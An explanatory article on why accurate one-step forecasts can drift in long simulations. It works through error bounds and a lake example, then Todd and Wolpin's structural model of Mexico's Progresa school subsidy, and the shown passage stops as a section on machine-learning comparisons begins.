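# Why accurate one-step forecasts can fail in long simulations

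## How small one-step errors grow when a model runs on its own output

A model of something that changes over time usually predicts one period ahead, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's or next year's school enrolment from this year's. To look further, a forecaster can run the model on its own output, using each prediction as the input for the next. Economists simulate the effects of school subsidies this way, and meteorologists simulate the weather. Each prediction carries its error into the next input, so a model that predicts one period very well can still be far off after many. Machine-learning researchers call this compounding error, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on programs that learn from rewards, gives it as the reason many practical methods run a learned model for only a few steps at a time.

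Some models have built-in restrictions, such as a family's budget or the conservation of energy, while others only fit patterns in past data. Whether these restrictions keep a long simulation closer to the truth depends on how errors grow, much of which can be explained with arithmetic.

### One series, forecast in two ways

Take an imaginary lake whose level returns slowly to normal. Each week the lake keeps 95% of the previous week's deviation from its normal level, and the weather adds a random change with a standard deviation (a typical size) of 1 centimetre. With x for the deviation in centimetres and ε for the random change:

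x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + ε(t+1)

The *state* of a system is the set of current variables that a model needs to predict the next period. Here it is the single number x, but the right state can be harder to find. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, simulated a point moving around a circle and recorded only its horizontal position. The point passes through the same horizontal position on its way up and on its way down, so one reading is not enough to predict where it goes next. A model given only the current reading had a mean squared error of 0.778 sixteen steps ahead. A model given the last eight readings had an error of 0.056, even when it was trained only to predict one step ahead.

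Suppose a storm leaves the lake 10 centimetres above normal. A *one-step prediction* starts from that observed level and gives 9.5 for next week. A *rollout* continues from each predicted level instead of a new gauge reading. It takes 95% of 9.5 to get 9.0, then 95% of 9.0 to get 8.6, and reaches 3.6 by week 20. The number of periods ahead, here 20, is the *horizon*.

In a one-step test over the same 20 weeks, the tester supplies the true level before each prediction. If the level in week 1 turns out to be 11 centimetres, the tester supplies 11 and the prediction for week 2 is 10.45, so the model's error in week 1 does not carry over. *Static accuracy* is accuracy measured in this way. The word "static" comes from econometrics. In the manual of the statistics program EViews, a static forecast is a sequence of one-step forecasts that use the actual previous values. EViews' *Forecasts with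 Lagged Dependent Variables* contrasts this with dynamic forecasting, which uses earlier forecasts in place of the observations. The econometrician Dave Giles (2013) points out in a blog post that only dynamic forecasting is possible for two or more periods into the real future, because nobody has the true values yet.

A one-step test resets the model to the observed data before each forecast. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the best one-step model has the same expected error at every point in such a test. Even a thousand-week test therefore only measures how well the model forecasts one week ahead.

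Between the one-step test and the full rollout are designs that differ in how often the forecast restarts. A *fixed-origin forecast* is one uninterrupted path from a single starting date, with no later data supplied. A *rolling-origin forecast* is a series of forecasts, each restarted from the observed state at a later date. Twenty weeks of lake data give one fixed-origin forecast of 20 weeks, 17 rolling-origin forecasts of four weeks each, or 20 of one week, which is the one-step test. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, favors rolling origins because a fixed origin offers only one evaluation point, while restarts cover many conditions. This suits a shop that renews its forecast every week, but it suits a simulation that will never be corrected less well, because every restart wipes out the accumulated error. Refitting the model at each origin makes little difference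 to this, because the restart supplies the observed state whether or not the model is refitted. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that machine-learning practitioners mostly just feed in the new observations and retrain now and then.

Engineers who fit models to measured inputs and outputs, a field called system identification, make the same distinction between *prediction* and *simulation*. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) explain that a prediction model uses the system's measured past outputs, while a simulation model calculates the output from the inputs alone. They warn that "a good prediction can fail completely to generate a reliable simulation". They also note that even a very simple linear model often predicts well one step ahead if measurements are frequent enough. Little changes between readings,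 so a low one-step error may reflect the sampling rate more than the model's quality.

### The error bound

F is the true rule that turns one state into the next, and f is the fitted model. If we ignore the random changes for now, the damage a small one-step error can do depends on two quantities.

The one-step error d is the largest gap between f(s) and F(s) at any state s on the true path. The *amplification factor* L, also called a Lipschitz constant, is the most by which one step of f can multiply the difference between two inputs. An error already in the model's input is therefore multiplied by at most L in one step. For a model of the lake, L is the fitted coefficient, such as 0.95.

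Let e(k) be the gap between the rollout and the truth after k steps. The rollout is at some state r, the truth is at s, and the next gap is the distance between f(r) and F(s). Put f(s) in between. Then the next gap is at most the distance from f(r) to f(s) plus the distance from f(s) to F(s). The former comes from the old error, and the model can multiply it by no more than L. The latter is a fresh one-step error, at most d. So

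e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + d

If the rollout starts from the correct state, e(0) = 0. After one step the error is at most d, after two steps d + Ld, after three d + Ld + L²d, and after h steps

e(h) ≤ d (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by L shifts every term up one place, so LS − S = L^h − 1, and S = (L^h − 1)/(L − 1). This gives the bound:

e(h) ≤ d (L^h − 1)/(L − 1), or hd when L = 1

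Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, states the bound in this form and adds a term for an initial error e(0), which contributes up to L^h e(0). *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the proof line by line and calls the argument standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Asadi and colleagues (2018) with the analysis for learned models.

With a one-step error of d = 0.01, the largest possible error looks like this:

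| Horizon h | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

The three models have the same worst one-step error, d. When L is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds d/(1 − L), here 0.10. When L is above 1, the total grows exponentially. In chaotic systems the true rule itself amplifies small differences, so even a perfect model diverges from the true trajectory if its starting point is slightly wrong.

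Errors grow in the same way when numerical analysts solve differential equations in small steps. They call the error of a single step from an exactly correct starting point the local error, and the accumulated error the global error. For example, the equation y′ = y with y = 1 at time 0 has the exact solution eᵗ. Euler's method with steps of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.1 each time. The first step gives 1.1, while the exact value is 1.1052, so the local error is 0.0052. After ten steps, at time 1, the method gives 2.594, while the exact value is 2.718. The global error is 0.125, about 24 times the local error of the first step. With steps of 0.01, the local error falls about a hundredfold, but the global error at time 1 falls only about ninefold because the method needs ten times as many steps.

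A numerical analyst can improve accuracy by taking smaller steps, but a forecaster usually cannot, because the one-step error of a fitted model comes from limited data and a simplified form. Cutting the step from a year to a month improves the one-step score, but the rollout then needs twelve times as many steps to cover the same time span.

The bound is a worst case. The model reaches it only if it makes an error of the full size d at every step, each error pushes in the same direction as the earlier ones, and every step amplifies by the full L. Real models may stretch errors in one region and shrink them in another, so *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) uses a measured gain over several steps as a practical monitor and does not claim that it certifies a constant for the whole system. The bound can still be larger than a static test suggests, because d is a maximum and such tests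 normally report an average. A model with a tiny average error may have a large d in states that are rare in the test data.

A small L also doesn't prove that a model is good. A model that always predicts the normal lake level has L = 0, and its rollout never blows up, but it is useless for predicting the level after a storm.

### Bias and noise

When L = 1, an error neither fades nor grows by itself, so the total error depends on whether new errors cancel. Errors with a consistent bias add up in proportion to the horizon. Schoukens and Ljung give a minimal example in which the true output equals the previous output plus an input plus a constant C, and the model leaves out C. Its one-step prediction is off by C each time, because the measured previous output already includes every earlier C. Its simulation is off by Ct after t periods.

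Independent random errors partly cancel. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) analyzes a quantity that changes each period by an independent random amount with mean square ρ, while the forecast stays at the starting value. The mean squared error after H periods is exactly Hρ, so the typical error grows with the square root of H.

A one-step test can miss a bias that dominates a long simulation. Suppose a model has a constant bias of 0.01 and the series has random changes with a standard deviation of 0.2. The one-step root mean squared error is 0.2002 with the bias and 0.2000 without it, a difference too small for an ordinary test set to reveal. After 400 periods the bias has added up to 4, which is also the typical size of the accumulated noise, and after that the bias is larger. In a simulation of many people or firms, the bias exceeds the noise much sooner, because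 independent noise averages out across them while a shared bias remains.

### A small mistake in one coefficient

Suppose a forecaster estimates the lake's coefficient from data and gets 0.90 when the true value is 0.95. Errors of this size are common. With 100 weeks of data, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03, so the estimate is less than two standard errors from the true value.

Over time the lake's level has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.95²), or 10.26, in squared centimetres. The wrong coefficient shifts each one-step prediction by 5% of the current deviation, which adds 0.05² × 10.26 = 0.026 to the mean squared error. The best possible model would have an error of 1, so this model is about 2.6% worse in the static test. It predicts that 0.90^20, or 12%, of a shock remains after 20 weeks, but the true figure is 0.95^20, or 36%. Summed over all the following weeks, a flood's true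 total effect is twice what the model predicts.

The opposite mistake makes an instructive comparison. A forecaster who assumes that nothing ever changes uses a coefficient of 1, which is also off by 0.05, and so gets exactly the same one-step score:

| Coefficient | One-step mean squared error | Share of a shock left after 20 weeks | Mean squared error 20 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (true) | 1.000 | 36% | 8.9 |
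| 0.90 | 1.026 | 12% | 9.5 |
| 1.00 | 1.026 | 100% | 13.2 |

Static accuracy cannot distinguish the last two models, even though the flood drains too fast in one and never drains in the other.

The last column also holds a warning against the opposite error, which is to blame the model for everything that goes wrong at a long horizon. Even the true coefficient gives a mean squared error of 8.9 at 20 weeks, nearly nine times its one-step value, because the weather of the intervening weeks is unknown. For a series with coefficient a and random changes of variance σ², Wang and colleagues derive the error of the correct model at horizon h:

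σ² (1 − a^(2h))/(1 − a²), or hσ² when a² = 1

For the lake, the mean squared error rises from 1 in the first week towards a ceiling of 10.26. The paper's experiment used a = 0.9. The fitted coefficient was 0.9001, almost exactly right, but the mean squared error still rose from 0.998 at one step to 5.10 at sixteen. Training the model on eight-step rollouts did not lower the error, because no training can make a model predict future random changes.

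*Drift* is the growing gap between a rollout and what happened, beyond the uncertainty that a correct model would also have. For the 0.90 model at 20 weeks, drift adds 0.58 to a squared error of 8.9, about 6%, which hardly anyone would notice on a single lake followed from an ordinary week. After a flood of 10 centimetres, the model predicts 1.2 centimetres in week 20, while the true expectation is 3.6. For one lake, that gap of 2.4 is still smaller than the random scatter, which has a standard deviation of 3.0. For the average of a thousand lakes with independent weather, the scatter shrinks to about 0.09 but the gap stays at 2.4. Drift therefore matters most for the questions long simulations are meant to answer, such as how a large change affects a whole population.

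This example also shows how loose the bound can be. The model's largest one-step error after the flood is 0.5 centimetres (5% of 10). With L = 0.9, the bound after 20 weeks is 4.4 centimetres, nearly twice the actual gap. It is too high because the formula uses the largest one-step error for every week, while the actual one-step error shrinks as the flood recedes.

Drift affects the spread of a simulation as well as its average. Many simulators add random changes at each step to produce a range of possible histories. If the 0.90 model adds changes matched in size to its one-step errors, its simulated lake has a long-run standard deviation of 2.3 centimetres, against 3.2 for the real one. With normally distributed weather, the real lake stands more than 6.4 centimetres above normal in 2.3% of weeks, and the simulated one in 0.3%, so a planner who used the simulation to set the height of a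 wall would build it too low.

A model that predicts the average next value perfectly can still be wrong further ahead. Wang and colleagues take a rule in which the next value is the square of the present one plus a random change of variance 1. Starting from 0, the best prediction for the next step is 0, and feeding that back into the model gives 0 for the second step too. The true average at the second step is 1, because the rule squares the random change from the first step, and that square averages 1. This problem does not arise when the rule is a straight line, as it is for the lake.

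### Why static accuracy overstates reliability

A model with a good static score can still produce an unreliable rollout for three reasons: its errors can grow as they feed back into it, its inputs can drift away from the training distribution, and it has to predict inputs that the static test supplied.

A one-step test measures only new errors, not *amplification* (the L in the error bound), which is how the model changes errors already present in its input. Studies that score the same models on both one-step and long-run accuracy find that the ranking can reverse. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that a simulator trained on one-step predictions was more accurate one step ahead than one trained on rollouts, but had 2.6 times as much error after two seconds (100 steps). *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of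 a learned model that a program used to plan routes between two rooms. Their one-step errors spanned a sevenfold range. At the longer of two planning distances, the two versions with the lowest one-step errors did worse than choosing actions at random, and the version with the lowest did worst of the three. The comparison covers only three models, which also differed in how much of the past they took as input, and this may explain part of the result.

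*Distribution shift* is the difference between the inputs used to fit a model and those it receives when it runs on its own output. *ROTE* (2026) states that in models that continue sequences of symbols, one early mistake can move the next input outside the range of the data, even when the one-step test error is small. Suppose the lake's recorded level never exceeds 8 centimetres and the lake spills over its banks at 15. A rollout that errs upwards may reach 15, and the data contain no examples of what happens there.

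A second version of the error bound makes this clear. The proof above used f(s) as the intermediate term between the rollout and the truth. The second version uses F(r), the true rule applied to the rollout's state. *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks* (2026) proves the bound in this form. L then belongs to the true system, and the one-step errors are those the model makes at the states its rollout visits. A static test never measures these errors because it only uses states that occurred. The earlier version has a similar problem because, although its d can come from the observed path, its L has to hold all the way between that path and the rollout, including regions without data.

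A related failure occurs when the unfamiliar input comes from outside the model. Schoukens and Ljung describe models of a wet clutch, a part that transmits force in the gearboxes of farm and off-road vehicles. Models fitted on signals whose strengths followed a bell curve failed completely on the short, spiky signals that the controller sent, and some became unstable. The engineers then designed test signals that resembled the spikes. That remedy is harder to apply to a rollout, because the unfamiliar inputs depend on the model's own mistakes. The shift in inputs can cause large errors when a program imitates a human driver, since a standard bound on such a program's error grows with the square of the horizon.

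The remaining reason is that a one-step test can use observed inputs that are unavailable in a real forecast. Many models predict one variable with the help of others, and Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's *Forecasting data and methods* notes that a forecaster must know or forecast those others first, which may be too difficult. Suppose rainfall accounts for three quarters of the variance of the lake's weekly changes, and the model takes each week's rainfall as an input. A one-step test on past data uses the rain that fell, and the typical error is 0.5 centimetres. In a real forecast, next week's rainfall is unknown, and if nobody can predict it, the typical error is 1 centimetre. At 20 weeks the error is 3.0 centimetres without the rainfall and 1.5 with it, although the model's coefficient is correct in both cases. Even a fixed-origin test on past data can miss this problem if the tester runs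 the lake level forward from a single date but keeps supplying the recorded rain.

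## A structural model of Mexican families and its test over many years

In 1997 the Mexican government started Progresa, a program that pays poor rural families to keep their children in school. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) describes how the agency in charge, which could not start everywhere at once, used the delay to run an experiment. The agency chose 506 villages for the evaluation and randomly picked 320 of them to begin in 1998. The other 186 villages, the control group, began around the end of 1999. A mother received the school money only if her child attended at least 85% of classes. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in grade 3 to 255 pesos for a girl in grade 9 (225 for a boy), because older children are more likely to leave school for work. With the smaller payments for food and health, the average family received about 55 US dollars a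 month, roughly a quarter of its income.

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) used the experiment to test a *structural model*, which derives behaviour from stated goals and limits, such as a family's preferences and its budget, and estimates those from data. A *choice constraint* is a rule in the model that limits which choices are possible, such as the budget or a minimum working age. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model only to families who had received no subsidy: 1,362 in the control villages, and 1,949 in the treated villages as they were in 1997, before the payments began. All were landless, so the model did not need to include farm production. They then predicted what the treated families would do once the money arrived. They also ran the model forward from each couple's wedding to the date of the survey, so the same model has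 both a one-step test and a rollout of up to 38 years.

### The choice for one child

Todd and Wolpin begin with a family that has one child and chooses, for a single year, between school and work. Schooling is worth a pesos to the parents, plus a random taste ε that differs between families and has a standard deviation of σ. If the child works, the family gains the wage w. It sends the child to school when a + ε is greater than w, so with normally distributed tastes

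probability of attending = 1 − Φ((w − a)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

A working 14-year-old in the survey earned about 8,000 pesos a year. At that wage, with a = 6,000 and σ = 4,000, a family sends the child to school only if its taste for school exceeds 2,000 pesos, or half a standard deviation, and 31% of families have a taste that strong. If the government pays 2,000 pesos for attendance, which equals ten monthly payments for a boy in grade 7, the subsidy offsets part of the lost wage. The taste then only has to exceed zero, so attendance rises to 50%.

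To make this forecast before the program exists, an economist needs a and σ. School was already free for everybody, so the economist can't estimate them from differences in its price, but can use differences in child wages between villages. If 31% of children attend school where the wage is 8,000 and 50% where it is 6,000, then a must be 6,000 and σ must be 4,000.

The budget alone gives much of this result, as Todd (2018), in *Structural Estimation and Policy Evaluation in Development*, shows in a set of lecture slides. Let s be 1 if the child attends and 0 if not, y the parents' income and b the subsidy. Consumption is then

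c = y + w(1 − s) + bs = (y + b) + (w − b)(1 − s)

A subsidized family therefore faces the same options as an unsubsidized family with an income higher by b and a child wage lower by b. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) used this equivalence to predict the subsidy's effect by comparing control families only with each other, which requires no formula for preferences. In the results Todd reports, the method predicted that attendance at ages 12 to 15 would rise by 7 percentage points for girls and 6 for boys, and in the experiment it rose by 9 and 3. But the data held suitable comparison families for only 66% of the children, and for only 49% when the hypothetical subsidy was twice as large. A model with a formula for preferences can extrapolate to the remaining children, but its predictions for them can be wrong without any sign of it in the data.

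### Choices over a whole marriage

In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a couple decides each year whether the woman becomes pregnant, up to age 43. They also choose whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school or stays home, with paid work as a third option from age 12. Children start deciding for themselves at 16, and the model covers the couple until the woman is 59. A family's consumption each year equals the parents' income plus the earnings of the children who work, and the family cannot save or borrow.

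Parents value consumption, the number of their children, the children's schooling and the help of children who stay at home. Sending a child to a distant secondary school lowers their utility, as does sending a child who has fallen behind to school. A child who attends may fail the year and stay in the same grade. The state therefore includes each child's sex, age and completed grade, the parents' ages, and the distances to the nearest city and secondary school.

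It also includes the family's type, which no survey records. The model has three types, which differ in their preferences, their earnings potential and how often their children fail in school. A family keeps its type for life. In the fitted model, 56% of families belong to a type in which 85% of girls aged 12 to 15 attend school. Attendance is 37% in the type that makes up another 36% of families, and 45% in the type that makes up the remaining 8%.

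Parents in the model think ahead. The *value function* V gives the most that a family can expect from the rest of its life in a given state:

V(state) = the largest, over all possible choices, of [value this year + 0.95 × expected V(next year's state)]

The economists set the discount factor, the weight on next year relative to this one, at 0.95 instead of estimating it. They solved the equation backwards from the last year, when the best choice is easy to find because there is no future to consider. Once they knew the value of each state in that year, they could find the best choice in the year before, and so on back to the wedding.

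To illustrate the method, suppose the one-child family makes a decision about school when the child is 14 and another at 15. A child who misses school at 14 finds it harder to return, so schooling at 15 is worth 4,000 pesos less to the parents. Averaged over the possible tastes, the better option at 15 is worth 8,791 pesos if the child attended at 14 and 8,117 if not. The difference of 674, multiplied by 0.95, adds 640 pesos to the value of attending at 14. Attendance at 14 is then 37%, compared with 31% if parents ignored the future. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos in both years raises these rates to 62% and 50%.

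In each of 30 fertile years, a couple can have a boy, a girl or no birth, which gives about 200 trillion possible birth histories. The economists therefore calculated the value function at only 2,500 states for each year and fitted a polynomial to estimate the others. They capped families at eight children, though 3% of the women in the sample had more. They also assumed that a child attends school only if all younger siblings of the same sex do, and works only if all older siblings work. For three brothers aged 12 to 15, these two rules cut the possible combinations of choices, including the choice about pregnancy, from 54 to 20. In 1997 about 5% of families broke the school rule and 1% the work rule.

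### Fitting one year at a time

Todd and Wolpin estimated the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. They assumed that the random shocks to tastes and incomes in one year are independent of those in the next. For a family of a known type, the probability of its record is then a simple product:

P(choices in 1997 and 1998) = P(choices in 1997, given the state in 1997) × P(choices in 1998, given the state in 1998)

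The likelihood averages this product over the three types, weighted by how probable each type is for the family. Couples married for seven years or less contribute their whole history since the wedding, also as a product of yearly probabilities. Every yearly probability is calculated using the state that the survey recorded. The estimation therefore rewards static accuracy, as it does for most of the models in the previous section, and does not penalize parameters that make a simulated family diverge from the real one after fifteen years.

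Two features do connect the years. A family's type has to fit all its choices together, and each yearly probability contains the value function, so a choice made in 1997 carries information about what the parents expect later. That information is reliable only to the extent that the theory is accurate. If parents look less far ahead than the discount factor of 0.95 implies, estimation can still fit their yearly choices by adjusting other parameters, and the model can then make wrong predictions over a lifetime.

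### What the restrictions rule out

What distinguishes this model from a statistical fit to the same surveys is its restrictions, which could limit drift in several ways.

Some of the model's rules are bookkeeping. Everyone grows one year older each year, a child completes at most one grade per year and only by attending school, no child under 12 works, and no woman over 43 becomes pregnant. A rollout that obeys these rules cannot produce a nine-year-old in grade 8 or a family with fifteen children. This limits distribution shift, because the model never has to predict how impossible families behave. The rules can be useful without matching the law. Mexican law sets the minimum working age at 14, but the survey found younger children at work, so the economists set the limit at 12 and counted the few working children below that age as at home.

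The model does not let families save, so consumption depends only on the current year's income, and an error in that income does not carry over into the next year's budget. If the model allowed saving and overpredicted income by 500 pesos a year, a family that saved the excess would have 10,000 pesos of imaginary wealth after twenty years. Leaving out saving prevents this buildup but makes the model wrong about any family that does save. Todd and Wolpin argue that this matters little, because in their estimates families gain almost nothing from smoothing consumption over time.

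Family types help keep long simulated histories realistic, because a couple that values schooling highly when its first child turns six still does when its last child turns fifteen. Without types, lasting differences between families could come only from chance or past choices, and the model would get their persistence wrong, an error like the one that made the forecaster's lake drain too fast.

But none of these rules determines how likely a choice is. A simulation in which 40% of 13-year-olds attend school satisfies all of them, even if the true figure is 70%. Errors in attendance also carry over from year to year. Among boys aged 13 to 15 in the survey, 86% of those in school one year were in school the next, compared with about 14% of those who were at work or at home. If these rates apply to a boy whom the model wrongly removes from school, about 72% of an attendance error, the difference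 between the two rates, remains the following year. This is probably an overestimate, since part of the persistence comes from lasting differences between families.

A constraint can also be false. Todd and Wolpin have to assume that a subsidy affects a family exactly as a lower child wage would, because child wages are their only evidence of how families respond to money. Attanasio and colleagues dropped this assumption, arguing that an extra peso may be worth more or less to a family when its child is in school, and that the experiment makes it possible to check. They estimated their model on treated and control villages together, and the published version of *Education Choices in Mexico* reports that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equivalent cut in child wages would. By itself, this difference would lead a model based on wages to predict too small an effect, but Todd and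 Wolpin's predictions were, if anything, too large. The two models differ in many other ways, including their samples, so the disagreement does not show which is closer to the truth.

Todd and Wolpin did not fit a rival model without the restrictions. They considered this impossible because their data had no variation in the price of school from which a purely statistical model could extrapolate. Their tests therefore measure only how far a restricted model drifts. Later work with machine learning provided a comparison.

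### One year ahead, with the subsidy

The strictest test is the forecast for the treated families in 1998. The economists estimated the model without any data on subsidized families, and they chose the form of the parents' preferences partly by how well it fitted the unsubsidized ones, so a good fit to the estimation data is weak evidence. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that holding a group back from the estimation reduces this problem. They add that random assignment to treatment has a further advantage, because a bad forecast must then come from the model rather than from hidden differences between the groups.

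For each child, the model received the family's observed state and predicted the year's choice. These are the percentages attending school:

| Children in treated villages, 1998 | Girls, actual | Girls, predicted | Boys, actual | Boys, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 6–11 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Ages 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Ages 12–15, behind in school | 71.4 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
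| Ages 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

The *mean absolute error*, the average size of the errors ignoring their sign, is 2.8 points over the eight groups. For all children aged 12 to 15, the predictions are within a point. The errors are largest for older children who had finished primary school but lagged behind, where the predictions are 7.2 points too high for girls and 8.4 for boys. But those groups contain only 66 girls and 96 boys, so chance alone would quite often produce errors of 5 or 6 points.

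The close match at ages 12 to 15 may also be partly luck. In the control villages that year, the model predicted attendance of 61.8% for girls and 68.8% for boys, but actual attendance was 66.5% and 72.5%. Judged by the gap between treated and control villages, the model also overestimated the subsidy's effect. It predicted gaps of 13.1 points for girls and 8.3 for boys, but the actual gaps were 7.9 and 3.8. In the subsidized group, this overestimate nearly cancels the underestimate of attendance without the subsidy. Each overestimate of the gap is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

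Other comparisons also suggest that the model overpredicted the subsidy's effect on boys. When Todd and Wolpin simulated the same boys aged 12 to 15 with and without the subsidy, attendance rose by 11 to 12 points. The experimental estimate is 3.8, 6.8 or 3.1 points, depending on whether one compares the treated boys with the control group, with the treated villages a year earlier, or with both. For girls, the simulated effect was also 11 to 12 points, and the experimental estimates range from 7.9 to 11.5. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that the forecast was better for girls, and add that in the full survey, which includes families with land, the subsidy's effect on boys was larger and close to that on girls.

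### From the wedding to the survey

For the long test, Todd and Wolpin gave the model only the spouses' ages and education at marriage and the distances to the nearest city and secondary school. The model then simulated every pregnancy and every decision about school and work until the survey year. In the previous section's terms, this is a fixed-origin forecast, with a horizon of 8 to 38 years. It covers the three groups without a subsidy, whose data they had also used to fit the model, so it tests drift but not the response to a new policy.

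Each cell of the table gives the percentage of children actually in school, then the one-year-ahead prediction, then the prediction from marriage:

| Children | Control villages, 1997 | Control villages, 1998 | Treated villages, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 65.3 / 61.6 / 58.2 | 66.5 / 61.8 / 58.5 | 62.9 / 61.8 / 56.6 |
| Boys 12–15 | 68.8 / 68.8 / 62.5 | 72.5 / 68.8 / 62.7 | 69.5 / 68.0 / 61.2 |
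| Girls 12–15, behind | 58.3 / 54.2 / 52.4 | 58.7 / 55.5 / 52.6 | 56.9 / 55.6 / 51.1 |
| Boys 12–15, behind | 64.0 / 63.9 / 56.4 | 67.4 / 65.3 / 56.8 | 64.2 / 62.7 / 55.2 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 40.9 / 40.2 / 41.3 | 44.4 / 45.3 / 41.0 | 30.3 / 37.3 / 39.6 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 59.0 / 55.0 / 51.1 | 57.1 / 53.0 / 50.1 | 52.6 / 51.7 / 48.9 |

The largest error in the simulations that start at marriage is 10.6 points, for boys who were behind in school in the control villages in 1998. For all children aged 12 to 15, the mean absolute error is 2.5 points one year ahead and 7.6 points from marriage. All of these long simulations underpredicted attendance, by 6 to 10 points. Sampling error in groups of this size is about 3.5 points, so most of the gap is drift. At ages 6 to 11, when nearly every child goes to school, the simulations from marriage were only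 1 to 4 points too low.

A tripling over decades is small compared with what the error bound allows, and a rough calculation suggests why. If 72% of an attendance error survives each year and the model adds a new error of the same size and direction every year, the total is 2.6 times the one-year error after four years and never exceeds 3.6 times. Errors also have less time to build up than the length of the marriage suggests, because a 13-year-old has made only about seven yearly choices about school. Todd and Wolpin pooled couples married for 8 years with couples married for 38, so we can't tell from their results whether the error keeps growing with the length of the simulation.

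Births show a more persistent bias. These are the percentages of women who became pregnant during the year, actual and then predicted from marriage:

| Women's age | Control villages, 1997 | Control villages, 1998 | Treated villages, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 17.9 / 21.2 | 17.0 / 19.6 | 17.3 / 20.8 |
| 25–29 | 16.7 / 20.0 | 14.6 / 19.4 | 16.4 / 19.8 |

The model predicted too many pregnancies in all six cases, by 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points. A woman who spent all ten years at the predicted rates would have about a third of a child more than at the actual rates. The error partly reverses at ages 30 to 34, where the predictions were too low for two of the three groups. But the effect of an extra birth does not fade as an error in attendance does, because the simulated child remains part of the family in the model's state and affects the parents' choices for their other children in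 later years.

A model can predict an average accurately and still get the distribution wrong. In the simulations without a subsidy, girls completed 6.29 years of school on average and boys 6.42, close to the actual figures of 6.30 and 6.41 for 16- to 20-year-olds in eligible families. But the model had 19.8% of girls and 22.8% of boys finishing grade 9, when about 31% of both did. Someone using the simulation to plan secondary school places would provide too few.

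### Effects beyond the experiment

Todd and Wolpin simulated whole marriages to estimate effects that the experiment could not measure. They estimated that if Progresa had existed since each couple's wedding, children would complete 0.54 more years of school, and families would have an average of 4.28 children instead of 4.24. Attendance at ages 12 to 15 would rise by about a percentage point more than it did in the program's first year. They also looked for a better payment schedule, and estimated that moving the money from the early grades to grades 6 to 9 would add a further 0.14 years of schooling for girls and 0.11 for boys, at about the same cost.

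Each of these figures is the difference between two rollouts, which may protect it from drift. If the model puts attendance 8 points too low both with and without the subsidy, subtracting removes the error. Some error remains if the drift depends on the subsidy, and no data exist to check whether it does, because the control villages joined the program after about two years. The gain from the better schedule is small enough that a modest difference in drift could erase it.

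Simulations that long also assume that child wages stay the same. As more children go to school, fewer are available for work, so employers may have to raise wages. Attanasio and colleagues found that wages did rise in the treated areas. When Todd and Wolpin raised wages by 25% in their model, the gain in schooling shrank to 85% of its original size for girls and 69% for boys. Attanasio and colleagues are also sceptical of the predictions about births. They note that the wages and incomes used to identify this part of the model vary between families for many reasons, so the estimates may not reflect how parents respond to incentives.

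The figures from Todd and Wolpin's tests come from their September 2003 working paper, whose abstract described the predictions as tracking the experimental results "closely". The abstract of the journal version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), has the same sentence without "closely". The milder wording fits the results for boys better. Both abstracts describe a test over the same time span as the experiment, and neither mentions the simulations from marriage.

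Economists still use such models to predict long-run outcomes from short-run data. In *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, Higbee (2026) asks how a government that wants more children to finish secondary school should design a second experiment. The Progresa data record only whether a child is currently enrolled, so Higbee fits a simpler model to them. In this model, parents value completing secondary school and choose each year whether to enroll the child, until the child is 18. Higbee solves the model backwards from that age. Using it to choose the second experiment cut the expected loss from picking the wrong subsidy by up to 70% compared with repeating the original design, which corresponds to a graduation rate about 1.5 percentage points higher.

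Those gains come from data simulated with the school-choice model itself. They show how much more precisely an experiment can estimate the model's parameters if the model is right, but they don't test its long-run accuracy. Graduation predictions are also sensitive to small yearly errors. If a pupil has three years left, attends each with a probability of 80% and never returns after dropping out, the chance of finishing is 51%. A model that puts the yearly probability at 85% predicts 61%. One can avoid the chain of yearly predictions only by waiting for the outcome. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?* (Parker and Vogl, 2018) did this by estimating the effect of childhood exposure to Progresa from people's economic outcomes in early adulthood.

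## The same families simulated with machine learning

Todd and Wolpin believed that no purely statistical model could forecast the effect of a subsidy that no family in their data had received. In *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, Chen (2018) tried to make such a forecast with five learning algorithms, trained on the data that Todd and Wolpin had published with their journal article. Chen gave the algorithms the same two tests as the structural model, the one-year forecast for the subsidized families and the long simulation starting at the wedding.

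Chen reports that the algorithms were more accurate than the structural model in the one-year test but less accurate in the long simulation, perhaps because choice constraints limited the structural model's errors. The tables only partly support this, because two of them give the wrong figures for the structural model.

### Five algorithms and their data

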